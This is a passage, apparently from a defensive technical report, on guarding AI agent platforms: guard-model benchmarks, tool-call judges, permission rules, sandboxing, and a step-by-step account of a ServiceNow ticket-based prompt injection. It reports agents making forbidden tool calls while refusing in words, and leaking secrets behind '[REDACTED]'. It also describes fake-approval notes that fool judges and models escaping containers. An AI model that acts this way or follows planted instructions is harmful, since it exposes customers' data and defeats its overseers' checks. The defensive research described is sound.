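In the nine tests from the first phase of the study, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 1% without new labels. The stored prompts then need protection, because when Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with selected harmful prompts, the reset probes flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

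Llama Guard and similar guards classify text, not the main model's internal activity, so replacing the main model doesn't change their scores on the same text. But the new model will write different answers and tool calls, and the guard may classify them less accurately. The platform should rerun the held-out test after changing the main model, the guard or the policy prompt. It can also run a new guard alongside the old one for a few days without enforcing the new guard's decisions, and label the items the two classify differently.

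### Disputed labels

Many of a guard model's apparent errors may be matters of opinion. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 32,460 items from nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. Three models from different companies labeled each item as safe or unsafe and named any categories it violated. The models did not fully agree on 12,327 items (38%), so people decided those.

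People disagree about labels too. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five models to label a multilingual benchmark and kept only the items on which at least four agreed. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. Some benchmark labels are wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a new guard, objects that an existing benchmark labels the prompt "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. The objection is fair, although guard makers benefit from such corrections.

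Labelling errors distort the measured detection rate most when harm is rare. If people wrongly label 0.5% of the harmless calls in the example as harmful, they add about 500 false cases to the 100 real ones. A perfect guard would then appear to detect only 17% of harmful calls. A second person should therefore check every item labelled harmful, and a third should settle disagreements.

The platform should also record how people voted on each text. Wróbel and colleagues collected seven or eight ratings per text and trained their guard on the share of people who put the text in each category, so the guard could learn which texts people disagree about. Models can draft labels, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on a multilingual testing exercise, found that people still had to check them, especially for subtle harms.

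### Recent comparisons of guard models

Many comparisons report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. F1 depends on how much of the test set is harmful. The guard with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would have an F1 of 94% on a test set that is half harmful, but only 15% on the example platform's traffic.

#### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on English prompts, about two thirds of them harmful. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy, 85.3%. Llama Guard 3, also with 8 billion parameters, allowed 97% of harmless prompts but detected only 22% of harmful ones.

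Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public datasets and created the other 145 for the study. Accuracy was lower on the new prompts, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Part of the general drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything scores worse on the new set even if it detects harm equally well.

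Assuming that each guard treated harmless prompts the same way in both sets removes the effect of the mix. On that assumption, Llama Guard 3 detected about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, even though its accuracy fell by 26 points. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, as its detection rate fell from about 91% to 30%.

One possible reason is benchmark contamination, where a model's training data includes test items. Young considers this plausible but notes that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also subtler and may have favoured the kinds of attack that Young expected to succeed.

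In 13.6% of its responses, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material requested. A harness should accept only the exact labels it expects, treat anything else as a failed check, and never show the guard's raw output to a customer. Some guards' accuracy also depended on the prompt template. Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 49% to 69% across seven templates.

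#### TRACE, GuardZoo and BabelSafe

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, and on 5,000 pairs of reasoning and final responses that four models wrote for those prompts. The guards' average F1 was 76% on prompts, 71% on final responses and 66% on reasoning. A platform that runs its own model and checks its reasoning should therefore expect a guard to make more mistakes on the reasoning than on prompts or final responses.

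The best guard on prompts was the 8-billion-parameter PolyGuard, which missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. On the example platform, it would raise about 9,100 false alarms a day, and only 1% of its flags would be correct. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers took harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another, so a guard could do well partly by recognising differences in style.

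Mo and colleagues tested guards on GuardZoo before and after training them on its 15 categories. Training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from 70% to 88%, which suggests that many of its earlier errors came from applying a different policy. They also built RouteGuard, in which one model chooses which of five specialised guards should check an item. RouteGuard was 89% accurate overall, the same as the best single guard trained on the data.

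RouteGuard named the right categories more accurately than the trained Llama Guard 3 on two datasets that the team had excluded from training, with an F1 of 53% compared with 46%. But on the simpler task of finding unsafe items, both guards' F1 fell from over 90% to 66%, and the trained Qwen3Guard's fell from 91% to 37%. Harmful items are probably rarer in the excluded datasets, which would lower F1 by itself, but the large difference between guards suggests that some had overfitted to their training sources.

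BabelSafe (Zhao et al.) tested 11 existing guards in 13 language settings against rules taken from AI regulations and official guidance. Llama Guard 4 detected 30% of simple violations and 16% of harder ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard detected 94% and 72%, but unlike Llama Guard 4, it was given the relevant rule with each item, which may explain much of the gap. The team's own guard, trained on BabelSafe data, scored highest.

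The table compares results for five guards that appear in more than one study. The last three columns give figures for prompts or a mix of prompts and conversations, all for the guards as released.

| Guard | Young: harmful prompts detected | Wu and colleagues: F1 | Mo and colleagues: F1 | Zhao and colleagues: simple violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 58% | 48% | 25% | 46% |
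| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 22% | 73% | 70% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Not tested | 67% | Not tested | 30% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 82% | 88% | 80% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Not tested | 87% | Not tested | 94% |

The small Llama Guard 3 detects more harm than the larger one in two of the studies but has a much lower F1 in the other two. Its false positives explain most of this discrepancy. On BabelSafe's simple prompts, it flagged 46% of the harmful items and 46% of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

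Vendors' own scores are an even weaker guide to how a guard will perform on the platform's traffic. According to Wróbel and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 achieved an F1 of 94% on English responses in its developers' tests. Wu and colleagues measured 65% in their own tests. Both figures can be right, because a vendor usually tests a guard on the policy it was trained for, with similar labels and a much larger share of harmful items than a platform would see. Contamination can inflate the score further. A private test set avoids contamination, as long as the platform doesn't send it to a hosted guard whose operator may train on it.

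### Languages, dialects and over-blocking

A guard model's average score can hide poor performance for a group of customers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five systems in 11 languages, using hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults, and harmless messages that resemble hate, such as those that quote abuse to condemn it.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
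|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Italian | 26% | 11% | 59% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes moderation software, and they tested the guards on hate speech rather than the AI model requests they were built to check. The harmless messages were also deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce far fewer false positives. The differences between languages are still informative, because a platform that measured only false positives would have concluded that Qwen3Guard served Hindi speakers best.

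Dialects can cause similar problems within one language. Sabadin and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

A guard model's performance can differ between languages, so a platform has to test each language its customers use. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 17 of the 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. Llama Guard 4 was the exception, with an F1 of 69% in English and 57% in Chinese.

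These tests need enough items to separate real differences from chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a guard had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 items per language would show a gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and worst. To detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, a platform needs about 200 items per language. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These counts apply separately to the harmless items used to compare false positives and the harmful items used to compare misses.

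*TWGuard* (2026), a paper about a guard for Taiwan, reports from field use that over-blocking, the flagging of harmless requests, can badly degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Wróbel and colleagues warn that users may switch safety features off altogether. On an agent platform, a false alarm can also leave a task half done, with some files changed and others not.

Strict settings can make over-blocking much worse. When Sabadin and colleagues also counted the smallest Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as a flag, it flagged 78–85% of the harmless look-alikes in ten of the languages. A platform can check for this by including harmless requests about sensitive subjects in its test set, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a security tester's question about malware. It should also make it easy for customers to report wrong blocks, because those reports provide new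 test items.

### When attackers adapt to the guard

Most of these tests used fixed prompts, but a real attacker can see that a request has failed and try something else. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that held up against a fixed set of attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences, and another that reported success rates above 90% against twelve. It adds that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is usually not measurably harder to evade.

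Those studies covered several kinds of defence, not only guard models. But *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that its own detector blocked none of the optimised attacks in one test, even though they targeted the main model, not the detector.

Critics therefore regard filters as weak security, because a strong control should work against someone who understands it and can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past a guard, 22 attempts give the attacker a 90% chance of at least one success, so a guard that detects 90% of the attacks in a test set may offer little protection against a persistent attacker. It can even make a platform less safe if the operator gives agents wider permissions because of it.

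Supporters reply that most misuse is not so persistent. Many people will type a plainly harmful request and give up when the platform refuses it, and the best guards detect about 90% of harmful prompts in familiar public datasets. Filters also make attacks take more time and effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates Anthropic's classifiers partly by how many hours testers need on average to find a serious weakness, and how many weaknesses they find per thousand attempts. These measures reflect the effort an attack takes better than a detection rate on a fixed list does.

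The supporters' argument is convincing for ordinary misuse and for attacks that must succeed many times. It is much weaker when one success is enough, such as when an agent could send a customer's whole database to a stranger. In such cases, the platform should set the agent's permissions as if the guard did not exist.

Filters also record failed attempts, so the platform can act against the account that made them. If it suspended customers after five flags, the attacker with a 10% chance per attempt would have only a 41% chance of succeeding before the suspension. But at a 1% false positive rate, a 30-step task produces 0.3 false alarms on average, so the rule would also suspend an honest customer after about 17 tasks. It would be better to have a person review accounts that get far more flags per call than those of similar customers.

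## Guarding tool calls and untrusted content

A guard model that checks for harmful text can miss an agent's most damaging actions, because the tool calls that carry them out may contain no harmful words. "Send this file to that address" is a routine request if it comes from the customer, but data theft if it comes from a web page the agent has just read. A guard needs information about where the instruction came from and what the platform allows to tell the two apart.

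Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of agent actions. On a curated set of 60 tool calls, the guard flagged 85% of the policy violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, it flagged 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the customers' tasks. The second set contained 35 attackers' goals, so the 54% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The guard was also given those goals as bare instructions, without the tool calls or history a real agent would have. Ray attributes the drop to categories of harmful content that only partly match the rules an agent can break.

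In another test, Ray changed only the source of an instruction. For each of 123 AgentDojo tasks, the guard was given the same tool call twice, once with the instruction coming from the customer and once from a tool's output. A guard given only the call can do no better than chance, or 50%. With the context included, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised version as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model reached only 56%, because it gave both versions the same score in 108 of the 123 pairs. Real histories are messier than these pairs, but a guard needs both the context and enough ability to use it.

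### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office suite. Across these four environments, it has 97 customer tasks and 35 attacker goals. In each run, the agent works on a customer task while its tools return content containing an instruction that serves an attacker goal. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 949 runs.

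Code written for each task then checks whether the agent did what the customer wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Both results matter because a guard that blocked every call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from completing any task.

### Refusing in words while acting

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse to act on them. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked for data the models should not release. The requests often included a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get a model to break its rules. They counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message.

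Even when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation first, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them. Some of these models may have looked at the data first and then decided to refuse, but on a real platform the call would already have run. GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real social security number or password in the tool call, which a filter that checked only the message would have missed.

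It is less certain how often agents refuse a request and then make the unsafe call anyway. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) found only one such case in 1,600 unguarded runs. Newer models don't fully explain the difference from Cartagena and Teixeira's results, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. The scenarios and scoring probably matter more. In four of Cartagena and Teixeira's six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. Verma and colleagues' agents still made unsafe calls, but without refusing first. In both studies, checking the model's text was a poor substitute for checking its tool calls.

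### Where a harness can check

An agent's run offers five places for a check, and each has different information available.

| Checkpoint | What a check can use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content, before the model reads it | The text and its source | Instructions worded like ordinary requests |
| Tool description, when the platform adds or updates a tool | The wording, and any change since someone approved it | What the tool's code really does |
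| Proposed call, before the harness runs it | The tool, its exact arguments, the customer's request and the earlier steps | Harm that depends on facts outside the history |
| Tool result, before it enters the history | What the call returned, including secrets or new instructions | Damage the call has already done |
| Final answer, before the customer sees it | The text the customer will read | Everything the agent did on the way |

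Checking the proposed tool call is the most valuable, because it is the last chance to stop an email or a deletion. Tool descriptions are the easiest to check. They rarely change, so a person can review each one once and the harness can reject any version that differs from the approved text.

A check on tool results can keep a secret out of the model's context even if the call that fetched it was allowed. A check on the final answer can stop the agent from showing a customer someone else's data, but it can't undo a transfer.

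### Injection detectors and LlamaFirewall

An injection detector is a classifier that estimates whether incoming content contains instructions aimed at the model. It is usually small enough to run on every tool result. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, is a small language model that labels text instead of generating it.

Meta's second version of this detector is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guards for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes three parts:

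- PromptGuard 2 detects jailbreaks and injected instructions.
- Agent Alignment Checks uses a model to read the agent's reasoning and look for signs that someone has changed its goal.
- CodeShield analyses code that the agent writes, without running it, and looks for insecure or dangerous patterns.

Meta reports that PromptGuard 2 outperforms earlier detectors and that the alignment checks, though still experimental, stop injections better than earlier approaches. It presents the whole system as a final layer of defence.

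The alignment checks depend on reasoning that many platforms can't see, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt it. Even readable reasoning can mislead. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak in its reasoning and wrote that it would not help bypass security. It then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether to allow the requests. An auditor that looked only for harmful intentions could easily have passed this run.

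Detectors cause trouble for ordinary users because ordinary content often contains instructions. A support ticket might include a request to reset a password, and a README file might list commands for developers to run. If the harness deletes every passage that looks like an instruction, the agent may lose information it needs. False alarms also add up over a long agent run, as the previous section explained. A milder response to a flag is to let the agent keep reading but take away its tools for sending data or changing records. The user would lose some automation but still get an answer.

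### Models that judge proposed calls

A model can also judge each tool call before the harness runs it, using the customer's request and the agent's history. RAIL Guard, from Responsible AI Labs, does this and can send a blocked call back to the agent with an explanation so the agent can revise its plan.

Verma and colleagues compared four conditions across 400 scenarios and four models. The table shows how often the agents made unsafe tool calls and how often each guard flagged something harmless.

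| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | – |
| Check the model's text only | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| Check each call before it runs | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Check each call and let the agent revise its plan | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% | 1.7% |

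The full system cut unsafe calls by only a third. On average, checking calls was not significantly better than checking text (*p* = 0.744). Checking calls worked better for three of the models, but checking text worked much better for Claude, which tended not to act when it refused in words. A platform should therefore test a guard with the model it uses.

The guard does not seem to have reduced task completion much. The paper's text gives completion rates of 70–71% in all four conditions, while one of its charts shows 34–38%, but neither set of figures shows a loss.

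In Ray's live AgentDojo tests, the guard interfered much more with the agent's work. A 7-billion-parameter agent completed 949 runs while a second model scored the risk of each proposed tool call and blocked those that scored above a threshold. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78% of all calls and the agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%. In the office suite, where no attack had succeeded without a guard, task completion fell from 26% to 16%. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls and barely affected task completion, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

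Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. When Ray repeated 389 of the runs, the stricter judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the judge was running. A platform therefore has to run the agent with the guard switched on to measure the guard's effect, because it can't predict that effect by scoring old logs.

#### What a judge can guarantee

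Statistics can put a limit on how often a judge misses violations, but the limit is expensive. The platform collects *n* examples of real violations and has the judge score them. If a run has *H* steps and the platform accepts a chance δ of missing a violation somewhere in the run, it sets the threshold at the *k*th lowest of those scores, where

*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)δ / *H*⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The harness blocks every call that scores at or above the threshold. For a 30-step run and a 5% limit, *k* is (*n* + 1)/600 rounded down, which is zero unless the platform has at least 599 examples. With fewer, this method can meet the limit only by blocking everything.

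Ray's AgentDojo data had 35 violations, half of which were used for testing. At a 5% limit for a single step, all 23 judges Ray tested had to block everything. At 10%, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model still blocked 78% of harmless tasks.

The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the examples, but an attacker can craft violations that don't. Ray added a 16-token note to each violation claiming that an administrator had already approved it. Eight of 11 judges then missed significantly more violations, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points. A harness can reduce this risk by checking approvals against its own records and keeping untrusted claims of approval out of the judge's prompt.

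### Models that judge the whole run

A guard that checks one tool call at a time can miss an attack spread over several. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which sequences of individually harmless calls succeeded as attacks more than 90% of the time. A trajectory guard checks the whole run, including tool calls and their results.

Guard models trained on chat do badly at judging agent runs. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested several on ATBench, a set of recorded agent runs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 7.3%, and the smallest Qwen3Guard had 9.8%. They then retrained that Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log, and trained it to represent the different forms of a case similarly. The resulting model, UniGuard, reached 66.4% with only 0.6 billion parameters, close to GPT-5.2's 66.5%.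 AgentDoG, a 4-billion-parameter guard built for agent runs, reached 71.1%.

Retraining also cut the average gap between the guard's confidence and its accuracy from 49 percentage points to 8. A platform could therefore act automatically on confident verdicts and send the rest to a person or a larger model. On ATBench, that would mean reviewing about 27% of runs, which is a lot of work for a busy platform.

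An F1 of 66% is also too low for a guard to work alone. If its precision and detection rate were equal, it would miss a third of unsafe runs, and a third of its flags would be wrong. The training logs were synthetic, and real ones may be harder to judge. A verdict on a finished run can support an investigation, but to prevent harm, the harness has to run the guard on the unfinished log before each risky call.

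### Guards that predict consequences

Some actions look safe but cause harm several steps later. Predictive guards use a model, called a world model, to forecast the consequences of a proposed action. The harness can show the forecast to the agent as advice, or block a risky action until the agent proposes a safer one.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares both uses against a baseline without prediction. The table gives its results on digital office work. The safety score measures how well agents kept within their limits on tools, resources and information. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

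| Model | Safety: none / advice / enforced | Task completion: none / advice / enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Advice made two of the four models less safe. Enforcement made all four safer on office tasks but used 6.3 times as many tokens per task. In simulated household tasks, enforcement lowered the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe for three of the four models. At the prices agent platforms pay, the extra tokens may be a bigger obstacle than that drop.

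Some of the safety improvement seems to come from interrupting the agent rather than from the forecasts themselves, and a platform could interrupt it more cheaply. When the researchers replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text for Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. Several of the world models also became much worse at spotting risks beyond the next step, although anticipating those risks is the main reason to use one. For now, enforced prediction makes most sense for a few high-stakes, irreversible actions.

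### Rules that don't depend on a model's judgement

A deterministic rule gives the same answer every time, regardless of the surrounding text. The simplest is a permission list, which names the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. An agent that sorts support tickets might have permission only to read the current ticket and set its category. An injected instruction to send an email would then fail.

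Rules can also keep count. Suppose an agent may send each recipient at most *c* dollars a day. The harness stores the amount *s* already sent to that recipient today and blocks a new transfer of *v* dollars if

*s* + *v* > *c*

With a cap of $500 and $420 already sent, the harness allows a transfer of $80 and blocks one of $100. This check needs a reliable clock and record of transfers, but not a language model.

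Ray proves which policies a gate of this kind can enforce exactly, without blocking any compliant sequence of actions. For such a policy, every breach must become certain at some step, and the gate must be able to detect that step from the actions so far. Spending caps meet these conditions, and so does a ban on sending anything after the customer withdraws access. "Every payment must eventually get a confirmation" does not, because the gate can't determine at the time of payment whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't reverse the payment afterwards. The platform could instead refuse a second payment until the first is confirmed, which the gate can enforce.

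Other policies depend on meaning. To enforce "Never email personal data to an unapproved address", code can check the address against a list, but it can't reliably tell whether the email contains personal data. A cautious operator could block all email to unapproved addresses, but this would also stop harmless messages to new contacts.

The proof also holds only if someone has written the right policy. Ray shows that if a rule language is too expressive, no program can determine in every case whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. Simple permissions, caps and quotas avoid this problem, which is a good reason to keep the rule language small.

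#### How well rules work

Cartagena and Teixeira ran their agents with and without enforced rules. With neutral system prompts, enforcement reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. An agent may therefore keep trying after a call is blocked, so the platform should limit retries.

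The rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs on legitimate tasks, ranging from 0% for Claude to 14.2% for DeepSeek. In one case, DeepSeek had to check a single setting, found it, and then requested the entire configuration, which the rule counted as exposing secrets. The task was harmless, but blocking the unnecessary request was arguably right. The policy gate described earlier, which was tested against dishonest routers, blocked 1.0% of harmless items, so well-fitted rules need not disrupt much legitimate work. Their main drawback is probably that someone has to write and update them for every kind of task.

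Rules that search for dangerous patterns are more limited than model judges. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) added hand-written rules for cloud systems to an existing set, which raised accuracy on new examples from 48% to 56%. Accuracy did not improve in three categories where intent mattered, such as database access and software dependencies. Four model judges scored about 84–85% on the same examples. A command that uploads usage statistics can differ from one that uploads stolen data only in its destination. A list of permitted destinations would catch some of these attacks, but not those that misuse a permitted destination.

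Yang's own system combines rules with a judge, and in replayed traffic it never blocked a harmless action outright. This was partly because it issued a warning or requested a review when the judge flagged a possible problem. Waiting for a review still interrupts an unattended agent.

Formal logic can make more complicated rules precise. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a solver to check proposed actions against fixed rules. Each check took an average of 0.44 milliseconds. The researchers reported no successful attacks or false positives, but only in their own scenarios.

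#### Separating instructions from data

Permission lists limit what an injected instruction can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to stop untrusted text from determining the agent's actions at all. One model receives only the customer's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted content and extracts the values the plan needs. The code that runs the plan tracks where each value came from and checks it against the platform's rules before each tool call.

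For example, if a customer asks the agent to summarise an invoice and email the summary to a colleague, the plan contains one read and one email. Text in the invoice can't add a bank transfer, because the model that wrote the plan never saw the invoice. The text can still corrupt the summary, since the second model has to read it. If the plan took the colleague's address from the invoice, an attacker could also redirect the email, so the platform needs to accept only recipients from the customer or an approved address book.

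The separation makes the agent less flexible. No one can write a safe plan for "Read this email and do whatever it asks" before reading the email, and a coding agent usually decides its next step from the error message it has just received. CaMeL therefore suits tasks with predictable steps, such as processing invoices or booking travel. For open-ended work, the platform must either ask the customer to approve a new plan or give the agent fewer tools when it reads untrusted text.

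### A support ticket that steered several agents

ServiceNow sells software that many companies use to handle support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can ask one another for help. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni used an ordinary ticket to turn this feature against an administrator. AppOmni describes the attack:

1. A user with few privileges created a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of another ticket, which that user couldn't open, into this one.
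2. The description added that an agent unable to do this could look for others that could.
3. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket.
4. That agent followed the description and recruited a second agent, which could read and update records.
5. The second agent copied the restricted ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

The agents had the administrator's privileges because by default they run with the privileges of whoever starts the task. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data outside the company.

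A check on retrieved content could have stopped the attack, but ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout and did not stop it. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2025) describes the company's guard as checking both the requests sent to models and their responses. A better detector might have caught Costello's wording, but an attacker could then have tried different wording.

Limiting which agents could discover each other would have helped. By default, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same assistant in one team and made them discoverable. If the categorising agent had been in a separate team, it would have had no other agents to recruit. Checking tool descriptions would not have helped, because the agents and their tools were genuine.

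The proposed tool call was the best place to stop the attack. A content filter would find nothing harmful in copying text between tickets. But a rule that a categorisation task may read one ticket and change only its category would have blocked both the read and the copy. A judge that compared the call with the administrator's request might have detected the mismatch. The harness could also have limited the agents to records that the ticket's author could open, although this would block legitimate work when an administrator sometimes needs an agent to compare a ticket with internal notes.

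After the second agent read the restricted ticket, a check on the tool result could still have marked the text as restricted and stopped the agent from writing it where the attacker could see it. A check on the final answer would have run only after the attacker had the data.

ServiceNow held that the feature worked as designed. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, and quotes Costello calling the finding "expected behavior" under the default settings. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the case as risk research, not an incident, because Costello was testing the system and there is no report of a real theft.

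ServiceNow's position is reasonable, because agents that specialise and cooperate are the product's main appeal, and customers can change the settings. Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would fix the problem, but that it would undercut the automation customers are paying for. That is too pessimistic for this attack, since AppOmni's own advice to separate agents into narrow teams would have blocked it without anyone approving each step. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks.

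Costello's argument that communication between agents should be off by default is stronger. AppOmni found that agents often ended up in the same team without customers realising it, and a warning in the documentation doesn't help an administrator who never opens the settings page.

TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* reports that in April 2026 ServiceNow demonstrated a gateway that can disable an agent and its tools after a prompt injection alert. ServiceNow planned to release it that August. The gateway could limit a long attack, but only if something detects the injection first. Costello's attack needed only one read and one write, so an alert would have had to arrive between them to stop it.

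## Isolating the code an agent runs

The harm an approved command can do depends on what it can reach from where it runs. A platform should treat all code from a model as potentially hostile, since a mistake by the model, planted instructions or a dishonest router may have made it harmful. A sandbox helps in all three cases because it limits what the code can reach.

Sandboxing doesn't reduce what the platform sends to the model provider. Anthropic points out that Claude Code sends prompts and the files it reads to the provider with or without a sandbox.

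### What a sandbox has to protect

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. To open a file or start another program, a program asks the kernel by making a system call. A sandbox for agent code has to protect four things:

- **Files.** The code should reach only the task's files, and not the platform's keys or source code.
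- **Processes.** It should not be able to stop other running programs or read their memory, where secrets often sit unencrypted.
- **The kernel.** Code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine.
- **Other customers.** The code should not be able to read another customer's data, or crash or slow down that customer's agent.

gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a policy from an open-source sandbox project, ranks the ways a sandbox can fail. The worst is an escape, in which sandboxed code runs on the host machine. Next come reading the host's files, sending data out against the sandbox's settings, running code in a neighbour's sandbox, and crashing the host or a neighbour.

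Under the policy, an escape isn't a gVisor flaw if the operator has put the host's Docker socket inside the sandbox. This socket controls the software that starts containers, so code that can reach it can start a container with no sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that frontier models reliably escape containers with common misconfigurations of this kind, and sometimes manage harder escapes.

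### Operating-system restrictions

Linux can restrict a program without moving it to a separate environment. A seccomp filter determines which system calls the program may make. Landlock, a newer Linux feature, limits which files and network ports the program can use. Bubblewrap, a small command-line tool, can hide most files and all other processes from a program it starts. macOS has a similar system called Seatbelt, which applies the rules in a written profile to a program and everything it starts.

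*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that combines Landlock and seccomp to restrict what a program can do. It needs no administrator rights and starts a program in about 6 milliseconds.

Rules that depend on the details of a system call are harder to enforce. After a checker approves the network address a program has asked for, another thread of the program can change the address before the kernel carries out the call. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself. It leaves file rules to Landlock, which the kernel applies directly.

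The main weakness of all these tools is that the program still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in any permitted system call can let it escape. gVisor's introduction describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor competes with this approach, but Wang and Zheng also exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock is meant to stop.

### Containers

A container packages a program with its own files and libraries. Linux namespaces give it a private view of files, processes and the network, and control groups cap its use of memory and processor time. Nearly all Linux software can run in containers, and most platforms can already manage them.

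However, all containers on a host share its kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents on the container manager Kubernetes, warns that a single kernel flaw is enough for code to escape its container. It recommends stronger isolation for agents that run generated code. Containers also depend on a runtime, the privileged program that sets them up, and flaws in the runtime can be just as serious.

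### gVisor

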